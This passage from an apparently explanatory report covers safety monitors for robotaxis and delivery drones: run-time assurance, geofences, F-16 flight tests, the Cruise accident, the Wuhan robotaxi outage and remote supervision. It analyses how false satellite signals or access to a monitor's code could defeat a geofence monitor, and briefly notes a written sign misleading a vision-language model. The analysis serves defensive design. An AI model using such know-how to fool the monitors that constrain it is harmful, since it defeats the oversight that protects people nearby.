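Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as in this formula, but for complicated vehicles the calculation becomes too hard or rules out many safe states. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the vehicle's current state, many times a second, and check that it ends somewhere safe. For a car or a hovering drone, that could be a standstill in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might end in a holding circle. The F-16's system uses this second method. The method's weakness is that small errors in the data or the model grow as the simulation extends further ahead.

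### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s, has a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. An untrusted planner controls the vehicle until the monitor detects that the vehicle is about to leave the set of safe states. The switch then gives control to the backup, which might only brake.

Engineers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, a faulty planner may steer straight back toward the limit, and the vehicle can alternate rapidly between the two controllers. A "latched" design keeps the backup in charge until the vehicle meets a separate condition, such as a reset that a human operator supervises. Latching is safer if an intruder may have taken over the planner, but it makes a brief false alarm more disruptive.

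Other designs adjust the planner's command instead of replacing it. The filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the desired one:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −k × h.

Here h is the safety margin from the car example, and k is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly far from the boundary, but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero. A function h that can serve this purpose is called a control barrier function.

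Take a drone flying straight towards a boundary at 15 m/s, able to accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², with k set to 0.5 per second. At constant speed, its margin shrinks by 15 metres every second. Under full braking, the margin stays the same, because the stopping distance falls as fast as the distance to the boundary. The filter's limit on acceleration is therefore

5 × (0.5h ÷ 15 − 1) m/s².

The table compares the two designs at that speed, ignoring delays and position errors.

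| Distance to boundary | Margin h | Simplex | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 77.5 m | Planner in control | No restriction |
| 52.5 m | 30 m | Planner in control | May hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | Planner in control | Must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | Full braking, 5 m/s² | Full braking, 5 m/s² |

If the planner is already braking at 3 m/s² when the drone is 37.5 metres away, the filter changes nothing. A robotaxi passenger would probably prefer this gradual response to a sudden stop. However, the filter needs more computing power than Simplex, which is also easier to verify because its backup manoeuvre is fixed. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a simpler design may be preferable where size, weight and power limit the onboard computer, as they do on many delivery drones.

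### A drone approaching a geofence

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a vehicle's software must not let it cross. Suppose that the same drone has a Simplex monitor guarding a geofence around a school. It needs three distances:

- braking: 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres
- a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes take effect: 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 metres
- an allowance for position error: 3 metres.

The monitor therefore has to order the drone to brake when it measures the boundary as 30 metres away. Speed affects this distance most, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s, the monitor would have to order braking at 102 metres.

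Suppose an attacker uses false satellite signals, as in the White Sands trial, to make the boundary seem 20 metres farther away than it is. The monitor still triggers braking at a measured distance of 30 metres, but the real distance is only 10. The drone needs 22.5 + 4.5 = 27 metres to stop, so it crosses the boundary at about 13 m/s, having lost little of its speed, and stops 17 metres beyond it.

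Every part of the monitor has worked as designed. The flight record would show the drone stopping 3 metres inside the boundary, because the drone's measured position is still wrong by 20 metres. An engineer who checked only that record would not find the error.

A larger allowance would help only against small attacks. If the engineers raised it from 3 metres to 23, this attack would fail, but one that shifted the position by 40 metres would still succeed. The drone would also lose a 20-metre-wide strip of usable airspace along the whole boundary. The camera cross-check described earlier would be better protection.

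### Protecting the monitor from the attacker

Run-time assurance works regardless of why a planner gives a dangerous command, so a monitor that can stop a drone with a faulty planner can also stop one whose planner an intruder has taken over. This helps security only if the intruder cannot also reach the monitor's sensors, code or path to the actuators.

| What the attacker controls | Effect on the geofence | Possible protection |
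|---|---|---|
| The planner only | The monitor still stops the drone in time | The monitor itself |
| The position data | The drone brakes too late | An independent position source |
| The monitor's code or stored boundary | The boundary moves or disappears | A separate processor, with signed updates and boundary files |
| A direct path to the motors | The planner's commands bypass the switch | Wiring that lets only the switch command the motors |
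| Software on a processor that the monitor shares | The monitor runs late; one extra second adds 15 metres | A separate processor or reserved computing time |

A company could meet the mathematical conditions and still fail to meet those in the last three rows, because the equations for a drone's motion don't describe its wiring or processors.

The same gap appears when engineers verify a system in parts. For example, they show that the monitor gives the right order if its position data are accurate to within 3 metres, and that the drone stops in time if the motors obey that order. Each proof assumes something that another component has to ensure. If an attacker pushes the position error beyond 3 metres, the proofs no longer guarantee that the drone will stop in time, even if they contain no mistakes.

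The monitor also enforces only the limits engineers have written down. An intruder who controls the planner could keep the drone inside the geofence and fly it into a window, or make it hover until its battery runs out. Engineers can add a limit on battery charge, much as Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in a spacecraft example. Avoiding windows requires a map or a sensor that can detect them, which the attacker might try to deceive.

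### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They tested a system called Guardrails on VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software, covering 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position.

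Guardrails does not search for the smallest safe change. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. Singletary and colleagues chose this method because the usual filter needs derivatives that take a lot of computation for an aircraft model with many variables.

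In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the boundary, but the jet stayed inside. In another test, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet without breaking either limit. The pilot kept partial control throughout, and the system quickly returned authority when the aircraft turned away from a limit.

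Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the jet's response was more complex than the model predicted. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor.

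The pilot's hostile commands are a useful stand-in for a compromised planner. The paper reports no test with false position data, so it provides evidence for only the first row of the table above. It also reports no flight with an AI pilot, although VISTA can fly with one. The sample is also small. Even if the 14 test points were independent and typical of real use, a system that failed 19 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of technology, which is another reason to want independent tests.

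In the team's earlier work, which is closer to parcel delivery, a small four-rotor drone flying at more than 100 km/h stopped before reaching a vertical geofence. This shows the method can work on a light aircraft at high speed, but the same questions about false position data remain.

### Finding hazards in a neural controller's safety filter

A filter can fail even when its equations are correct, for example because another component sends it old data. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in a planned flight test. A neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another, and a filter would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. A second monitor would watch limits such as airspeed, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

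The analysis starts with the losses to avoid, such as an injury or a damaged aircraft, and lists six hazards that could cause them. Engineers then ask whether it could be dangerous to send each signal between components, to leave it out, to send it too early or late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.

The answers produced requirements for the lead aircraft's position report. The lead aircraft must check that each value is reasonable before sending it. The following aircraft must check it again on arrival, and use a contingency plan if the data are missing or too uncertain. The filter must prevent collisions and boundary violations, stay within the aircraft's structural limits and act only when necessary. If it can't correct a dangerous command, it must report an error, which automatically gives control to the safety pilot.

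A delivery drone has no safety pilot, so its designers would need another automatic controller that still works after the filter has failed.

The study also shows how easily an analysis can leave out attackers. It lists a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft as a possible cause of all six hazards, yet it assumes an "uncontested environment, with no adversarial interactions". The crew needed to be able to change the geofence during flight, so the engineers added a check that the aircraft was far enough from the new boundary to avoid crossing it. For security, a drone operator with the same feature should also check who sent the new boundary.

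### What ASTM F3269 asks of drone makers

Drone makers can use these ideas to seek approval for software that would not pass ordinary aviation checks. The standards body ASTM International published its first standard on the subject, F3269, in 2017 and revised it four years later. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) divides the design into an untrusted "complex function" and four trusted components:

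- The input manager checks incoming data and passes on only data that the other components can trust.
- The safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour and decides which function should be in control.
- The switch sends the chosen function's commands to the rest of the aircraft.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state.

The designer has to set limits for the aircraft in advance, and any violation counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The monitor also needs an earlier trigger threshold, so that the recovery function has time to work. In the geofence example, the limit is the boundary and the trigger is 30 metres before it. The standard allows a person to serve as a recovery function, but a remote supervisor could do that only where the aircraft can wait for a response.

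Trusted components need stronger evidence than the function they watch. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain a revision they worked on. They say that trusted components must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would normally require. If an autopilot's job calls for the strictest level, the monitor and recovery function must meet it, but the autopilot does not have to.

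The designer must also show that the protection covers every condition in which the complex function will operate. For each combination of speed, height and other conditions, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to deal with it. If a drone can fly in winds of up to 15 m/s but its emergency landing works only up to 10 m/s, the designer must either improve the landing or ban flights in winds above 10 m/s.

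In return, a manufacturer can use parts that lack the usual aviation paperwork, such as car components, and can update the complex function with less recertification. Less recertification could shorten the time between finding a flaw in a planner and fixing it.

Nagarajan and colleagues write that designers should protect the trusted components, especially the monitor, from corruption by untrusted data. At the time, the working group was still discussing whether the complex function's output should go through the input manager before reaching the monitor. The 2021 standard does not cover how hardware and software are integrated, so designers have to consider separately whether the planner and monitor share a processor. A drone could therefore have all four components and still let an intruder reach the monitor through the planner. To protect against attack, designers have to combine the standard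 with the threat analysis used for the parcel latch.

### Does driving in traffic have a safe set?

Keeping the drone inside its geofence is easy because the boundary is fixed and the drone can stop safely. Critics can object that a robotaxi in traffic is harder to constrain, because other drivers constantly change which positions and speeds are safe, and stopping in a fast lane may cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

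If other drivers can do anything, there may be no safe set. Suppose two cars are approaching each other on a narrow road, each at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If one crosses the centre line when they are 25 metres apart, they will meet in half a second. A car could rule out such a collision only by keeping off every road with oncoming traffic.

Engineers can get around this by stating what they assume about others. Suppose that a robotaxi follows another car, both at 25 m/s. The robotaxi takes 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s², and the engineers assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The robotaxi then needs a gap of

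(0.5 × 25) + 25²/(2 × 6) − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 25.5 metres.

If the car in front might stop instantly, for example by hitting a fallen tree, the last term disappears and the gap grows to about 65 metres. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. The company therefore has to choose between a stronger guarantee and a car that can keep up with traffic.

Calculating the safe set is also harder when many vehicles are moving at once. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial acknowledges that methods for finding safe sets in advance scale badly and that engineers can rarely write down every constraint. Simulating a backup manoeuvre from the car's current state is more practical because the simulation can use the latest positions of nearby vehicles. The tutorial lists research on keeping a car in its lane and avoiding collisions during lane changes, so engineers can apply this approach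 to parts of the driving task.

A more serious difficulty is that the monitor has to know what is around the car. A geofence monitor needs little more than a position, a speed and a stored boundary, but a traffic monitor also has to detect pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. That usually requires the same sort of complex software that run-time assurance is meant to keep in check. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off for aircraft. A simple check that a value lies within a fixed range is easier to verify than a more capable monitor, but it may not show whether an action is safe in the circumstances. In a car, a separate radar that triggers the brakes when something is close ahead would be easier to verify than a full perception system, but it could miss a cyclist approaching from the side.

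The objection therefore shows that run-time assurance cannot guarantee that a robotaxi will never crash. But a monitor could still stop a hijacked planner from speeding, following too closely or steering off the road, as long as its sensors are sound and its assumptions hold. Companies should publish those assumptions so that outsiders can check them against traffic data. For example, if cars on a certain road often brake harder than 8 m/s², a gap of 25.5 metres is too short there.

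## Stopping, landing or carrying on when something is wrong

A monitor that overrides the planner has to put the vehicle into another state, which for a car usually means stopping. Whether stopping is enough depends on how the system behaves after a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that researchers on automated driving often used the terms for this behaviour without defining them.

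A fail-safe system stops doing its job after a fault and moves to a defined condition that keeps people safe. For example, if an air hose bursts on a train, the loss of pressure applies the brakes. A fail-operational system carries on with its job, as a Waymo car does when its second steering motor takes over from the first. Stolte and colleagues also define a middle case, fail-degraded, in which the system stays safe but performs less well, as when a car loses one radar and slows down.

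The term "fail-secure" comes from building security and describes a system that keeps intruders out when it fails, even if that stops the service. The parcel latch described earlier is fail-secure because it stays shut when its controller cannot verify a command.

Safety and security can conflict. In a power cut, a fail-safe door lock unlocks so people can leave, while a fail-secure lock stays locked so thieves cannot enter. A robotaxi door has to open from the inside while staying locked from the outside.

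### The minimal risk condition

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this condition from the minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that gets the car there.

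The term "minimal risk condition" sounds more reassuring than its definition. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes it as the condition with the least risk in the circumstances, which may still be more risk than anyone would accept. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE's wording does not even require the risk to be the lowest possible.

In a Level 4 car, the driving software normally decides whether the car has to stop, though some designs give this job to a separate system. Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 possible reasons for a stop, including broken hardware, sudden ice, a passenger who interferes with the controls, and the car reaching the edge of its operational design domain. Two others on the list matter especially for security: an interrupted radio link, and a failure of the traffic management system, which may result from a cyber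 attack.

Under European Union rules, a fully automated car that has stopped because something is wrong can move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement every time. Kröger and Brettin found that neither regulations nor standards explain in detail how to get a stranded car moving again or remove it. The operator has to judge the situation mainly through the car's own sensors, which may be the parts that failed.

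### Choosing between the options

| Vehicle | Option | What it needs | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop in lane | Working brakes, and time for following drivers to react | On a fast road or a level crossing |
| Car | Pull over | Steering, a correct position, a clear view to the side and a free space | After a collision, if someone may be under the car |
| Car | Continue at reduced capability | Enough working equipment to reach a known stopping place | When the brakes are doubtful or an intruder may control the planner |
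| Drone | Hover | Battery charge, working rotors and a reliable position | When the battery is low or the position may be false |
| Drone | Return to base | Navigation and enough charge for the wind | When the fault may get worse on a long flight |
| Drone | Land at once | Controlled descent and clear ground below | Over a road, a crowd or water |
| Drone | Fly to a reserve site | Navigation, and a site that is close and empty | When the site is blocked or someone has tampered with it |

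If a car has stopped in a motorway lane, Kröger and Brettin see a strong case for moving it to the hard shoulder. But the link to the operator could fail halfway, a damaged car could swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move, so the operator may have no acceptable option. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping cars off roads where they could not make an acceptable stop, even if they can drive there well. A long tunnel without a hard shoulder might be one such road.

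How the car stops matters too. Some of Brettin's co-authors had taken part in earlier work that simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on a city street and braking in a straight line with another vehicle behind. Under their assumptions, this was unsafe. Suppose that both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both then brake at 6 m/s². The driver behind needs a gap of

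13.9 × 1.5 ≈ 21 metres.

If the car in front brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres behind it is enough. However, the front car then takes 32 metres to stop, instead of 16 with harder braking, which could be fatal for a pedestrian ahead. A car that cannot sense its surroundings cannot sensibly choose between gentle and hard braking.

A drone also has to consider its battery. Suppose that the drone in the earlier examples has 120 watt-hours left and uses 1,000 watts in forward flight. It can fly for 432 seconds. At an airspeed of 15 m/s, its range in still air is

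15 × 432 ≈ 6.5 kilometres,

but against a headwind of 8 m/s it is only

(15 − 8) × 432 ≈ 3 kilometres.

If the drone is 5 kilometres from its base, it can return on a calm day but needs a reserve landing site on a windy one. In practice it would also need some charge left for landing.

A drone needs an accurate position estimate to hover or return, and false satellite signals can corrupt that estimate, as they did at White Sands. A drone that detects a possible attack of this kind could land using a camera and a height sensor, but if it uses a vision-language model to interpret the images, a written sign could mislead the model, as in the CHAI experiments. A parachute reduces the impact of a fall, but it needs enough height to open, and the drone then drifts with the wind.

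### The Cruise accident of October 2023

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars was crossing a San Francisco junction with no passengers. In the next lane, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had crossed against the signal, and the impact sent her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from the investigation reports:

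| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 seconds | The Cruise car sends steering and braking commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 seconds | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | It stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
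| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect, but the car is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 seconds | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The car's initial stop was sensible but came too late. Braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact. The car then made her injuries worse by moving from where it had stopped to a position its software considered better. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had designed its cars to pull over after many collisions and stay put after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software mistook this collision for a side impact, so it directed the car to pull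 over.

Perception failed in several ways. The woman was so close to the car that its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. The software had lost track of her before the impact, although it still detected something in the way. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of the left side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person. The car was already in the kerb lane, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found that an error about the car's location also contributed.

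Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have kept the car still. More sensors might not have helped either, because one camera had already captured the evidence.

These details come from reports that Cruise commissioned from Exponent and a law firm, and parts of the technical report are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Cruise told regulators that the woman had landed on the ground in front of the car, but according to the reports, its remote staff saw her on the bonnet first.

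Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should know where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it should wait briefly for remote help. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Staff connected within five seconds, so a short wait would have given them a chance to intervene. Waiting would have blocked a lane, and Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

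Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary in the same situation. It estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet covering 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's now does, would have between five such collisions a quarter and one every six months, while a small test fleet could run for years without having one.

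### When a whole fleet stops

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, had stopped. More than 100 cars were stationary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Some spent nearly two hours inside, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

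One passenger saw a message on the screen that help would come within five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, heard from customer service that there was a network fault, and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, mentions several rear-end collisions.

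Police blamed a "system malfunction" without saying what had gone wrong. According to iFeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk strategy and made them stop where they were. This fits what the passenger heard, but Baidu had not published the cause when FintecDaily reported on the case in early September. If iFeng is right, the cars correctly followed a rule that was unsuitable for a ring road.

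The Wuhan service stayed shut for about four months and restarted in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler traffic. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles across China, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

Power problems can strand cars, as network trouble can. A power cut in San Francisco stalled many Waymo cars in December 2025. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in the city's holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A stationary car still uses power for its computers and sensors, so even one that has stopped safely cannot wait indefinitely.

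### Attacks that trigger safe stops

If a car stops whenever it loses its link or detects an obstacle, anyone who can cause either can stop the car. The phantom wall in the laser experiments stopped a test vehicle this way. Jamming the mobile network near a busy junction could affect every car there that depends on a connection. The Wuhan police did not report an attack, but the incident shows how much disruption one trigger could cause if it reached a whole fleet.

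Even one car can block a road. Suppose that a two-lane road carries 2,500 vehicles an hour and that a stopped robotaxi leaves one lane, which can carry 1,800. The queue grows by 700 vehicles an hour. If each takes up 8 metres and they queue in two lanes, its length after an hour is

700 × 8 ÷ 2 = 2,800 metres.

An ambulance could be stuck in the queue behind a stopped car. An attacker who could choose where several cars stopped might block every road to a hospital.

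The disruption can also outlast the attack, because staff may have to check each car before it moves. If ten people each need six minutes per car, they will take an hour to release 100 cars after the link returns. Cars that need a technician on site would take longer.

Delivery drones have a similar weakness. A jammer near a depot could ground every drone that returns to base when its radio link fails. If drones instead landed at once, a thief could use the jammer to choose roughly where a parcel came down. This is more practical than steering the drone with false satellite signals.

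Engineers have to assess a stopping rule for the whole fleet as well as for the individual vehicle. A rule that causes only a nuisance when one car stops in a side street for twenty minutes can shut down a city's main roads if a hundred cars follow it at the same time.

### When safety and security call for opposite responses

If a robotaxi detects suspicious commands coming through its mobile link, leaving the link fully open could let an intruder move the car. Cutting it would block the commands but might also cut off the passenger's emergency call and the video that remote staff need. After the Cruise accident, emergency responders used the car's communications system to ask remote staff to keep it stationary while they freed the woman. If the car had cut its link after the collision, they would have needed another way to reach the company.

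A graded response avoids an all-or-nothing choice by restricting only what the evidence makes suspect. A robotaxi might respond like this:

| Evidence | Response | What the car keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The link drops for a few seconds | Slow down and continue on local software | All driving functions |
| The link stays down | Drive to a planned stopping place | Driving functions and manual door handles |
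| Suspicious commands arrive | Reject all remote commands | Voice calls and outgoing video |
| An intruder may control the planner | A separate backup controller stops the car, and it stays there until someone inspects it | Brakes, doors and an independent emergency phone |

The car can reject commands and still allow voice calls only if a gateway like the one described earlier separates the emergency phone from the driving functions. Staying stopped until someone inspects the car is a poor response to an ordinary network failure, because it could recreate the Wuhan problem. The car therefore needs to distinguish a missing signal from evidence of tampering, even though an attacker may try to disguise one as the other.

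The system that chooses where to stop should not depend on the sensors or software that may be at fault. Kröger and Brettin give the example of nuclear power stations, which use emergency generators of different designs so that one fault won't disable them all. A robotaxi's backup controller could have its own radar and camera. It could also have a sensor under the car, since in the Cruise accident another lidar on the roof might have had the same blind spot.

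If the response to a failed link is agreed in advance, it depends less on the link itself. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car whose software cannot drive through roadworks, so a remote operator guides it. If the connection fails halfway, the operator cannot control the car and the software is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre.

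Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The safety case then depends on that system rather than on a mobile connection, whose reliability they consider almost impossible to guarantee. Under this rule, a jammer could cause only a controlled stop. However, the car could not use remote help in places where it cannot stop safely alone, and some of those may be where it needs help. They demonstrate the idea with a worked example, so road trials are still needed to show how often a car would need remote help but be unable to use it.

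China is moving in a similar direction. According to iFeng, a June 2026 draft of its mandatory national standard required automated cars to use their own systems to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the final standard sets requirements for triggering and carrying out minimum-risk strategies and takes effect on 1 July 2027. A Baidu company helped draft the standard.

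For a drone, the operator can store the lost-link plan on board before take-off and sign it along with the flight plan. The drone might continue for 10 seconds, hover for 30 in case the link returns, and then fly to a reserve site. At 1,000 watts, the hover uses

1,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.3 watt-hours,

or nearly 3 percent of a full 300 watt-hour battery. A predictable plan helps other aircraft stay clear, but an attacker who knows it can wait at the reserve site. The operator can vary the sites between flights and share them only with people who need to know.

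A car on a ring road could carry on to the next exit. If the exit is 2 kilometres away, getting there takes two minutes at 60 km/h, so the car needs local sensors, maps and computing that work for at least that long without a connection. But sending every car to the same exit would only move the blockage. Kröger and Brettin warn that a hard shoulder may not have room for several vehicles, so a fleet operator should assign different stopping places before the link fails.

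## What remote supervisors do, and how their commands are secured

Even with a good stopping plan, someone has to release a stranded car or confirm that a garden is clear for a parcel delivery. The harm that a supervisor's mistake or an intruder at the supervisor's desk can cause depends on how much control the supervisor has.

Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to the control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person *in the loop* must approve an action before the machine takes it. A person *on the loop* watches while the machine acts and can step in. A person *out of the loop* cannot intervene in time. A single flight can involve all three. A delivery drone cruises while a supervisor watches, swerves around a bird before anyone could react, and waits for approval to release its parcel.

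The work itself also comes in three forms:

- Remote monitoring means watching a vehicle's position, condition and surroundings without sending it commands.
- Remote assistance means sending advice or approval to a vehicle that keeps control of its own steering and braking.
- Remote driving means controlling the steering, braking and acceleration directly from outside the vehicle.

Companies combine these differently. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that its remote staff can only give information or advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. Waymo's agents do not continuously watch any car. Assistance can resemble remote driving, because a path drawn on a screen and a steering command may produce the same turn. With assistance, however, the car's own software still chooses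 the speed and can refuse the turn.

### One request for assistance

One of Waymo's examples begins at roadworks, where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car's software is unsure which lane they close. Together with the company's letter to the senator, it gives this sequence:

1. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close. It remains in charge of its own driving while it waits.
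2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers. Depending on the request, an agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
5. The car compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
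6. Waymo logs the exchange, and the agent returns to the pool to await a request from another car.

The exchange takes seconds on average. Waymo says its cars resolve most questions themselves before an agent answers, so many of the Californian requests counted earlier may never have led to advice. The cars still struggle with roadworks. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The article does not mention any part played by remote staff.

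In another of Waymo's examples, a car has to make room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars do not normally cross private driveways, but the agent's guidance lets this one do so. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also lets its staff approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior". Assistance is therefore most useful when it permits an exception to the normal rules, which is also when an intruder's advice would be most dangerous.

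### One supervisor with several drones

A drone supervisor's job is different because several aircraft are in the air at once. Suppose one person oversees 12 of the delivery drones from the earlier examples. Each drone follows a stored flight plan, so the supervisor watches a map rather than steering. The software brings an aircraft to the front of the screen only when it needs attention.

Drone 7 reaches the customer's garden, and its camera detects a shape on the lawn that could be a toddler or an ornament. The drone stops its descent, hovers and sends the supervisor a picture with four options: continue, wait, use the alternative drop point or bring the parcel back. The supervisor sees a toddler and chooses "wait". The drone checks that the command carries the drone's number, that the command has not expired and that the battery allows more hovering. If no answer comes within a minute,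 the drone brings the parcel back.

A stopped robotaxi can usually wait for an answer, but a hovering drone uses up its battery. If four drones request help at once and a supervisor takes 20 seconds to answer each, the fourth would have to hover for 80 seconds, using about 7 percent of a full battery. Under the one-minute rule, it would fly home before getting an answer.

The supervisor can also send the right command to the wrong aircraft. "Land now" might be safe for drone 7 over a park but dangerous for drone 8 over a motorway. The screen should show the aircraft's number and camera picture next to the command, and the drone should check what is below it before landing. Some commands have to reach all 12 aircraft, for example when an ambulance helicopter needs the airspace, so the function that sends them would be more useful to an intruder than any other.

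### Senator Markey's investigation

Most of what the public knows about remote staff for driverless cars comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions to seven companies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some of the company's agents worked in the Philippines. Markey's office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

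This is a critic's report. In the accompanying press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called for a federal investigation and announced that he was preparing legislation. He also published the companies' letters, so readers can check his conclusions. The table combines the letters with latency figures that some companies later gave his staff. Latency here is the one-way delay between the vehicle and the remote centre.

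| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
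| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential, and Waymo argued that it would show competitors its engineering progress. Nuro warned that disclosing some of the details he wanted could create security vulnerabilities. That is a fair reason to withhold a network diagram, but it is less convincing for how often vehicles request help. Californian filings have since revealed Waymo's rate, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

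Motional instead disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. This suggests that its cars have become better at passing such obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they request help less often overall.

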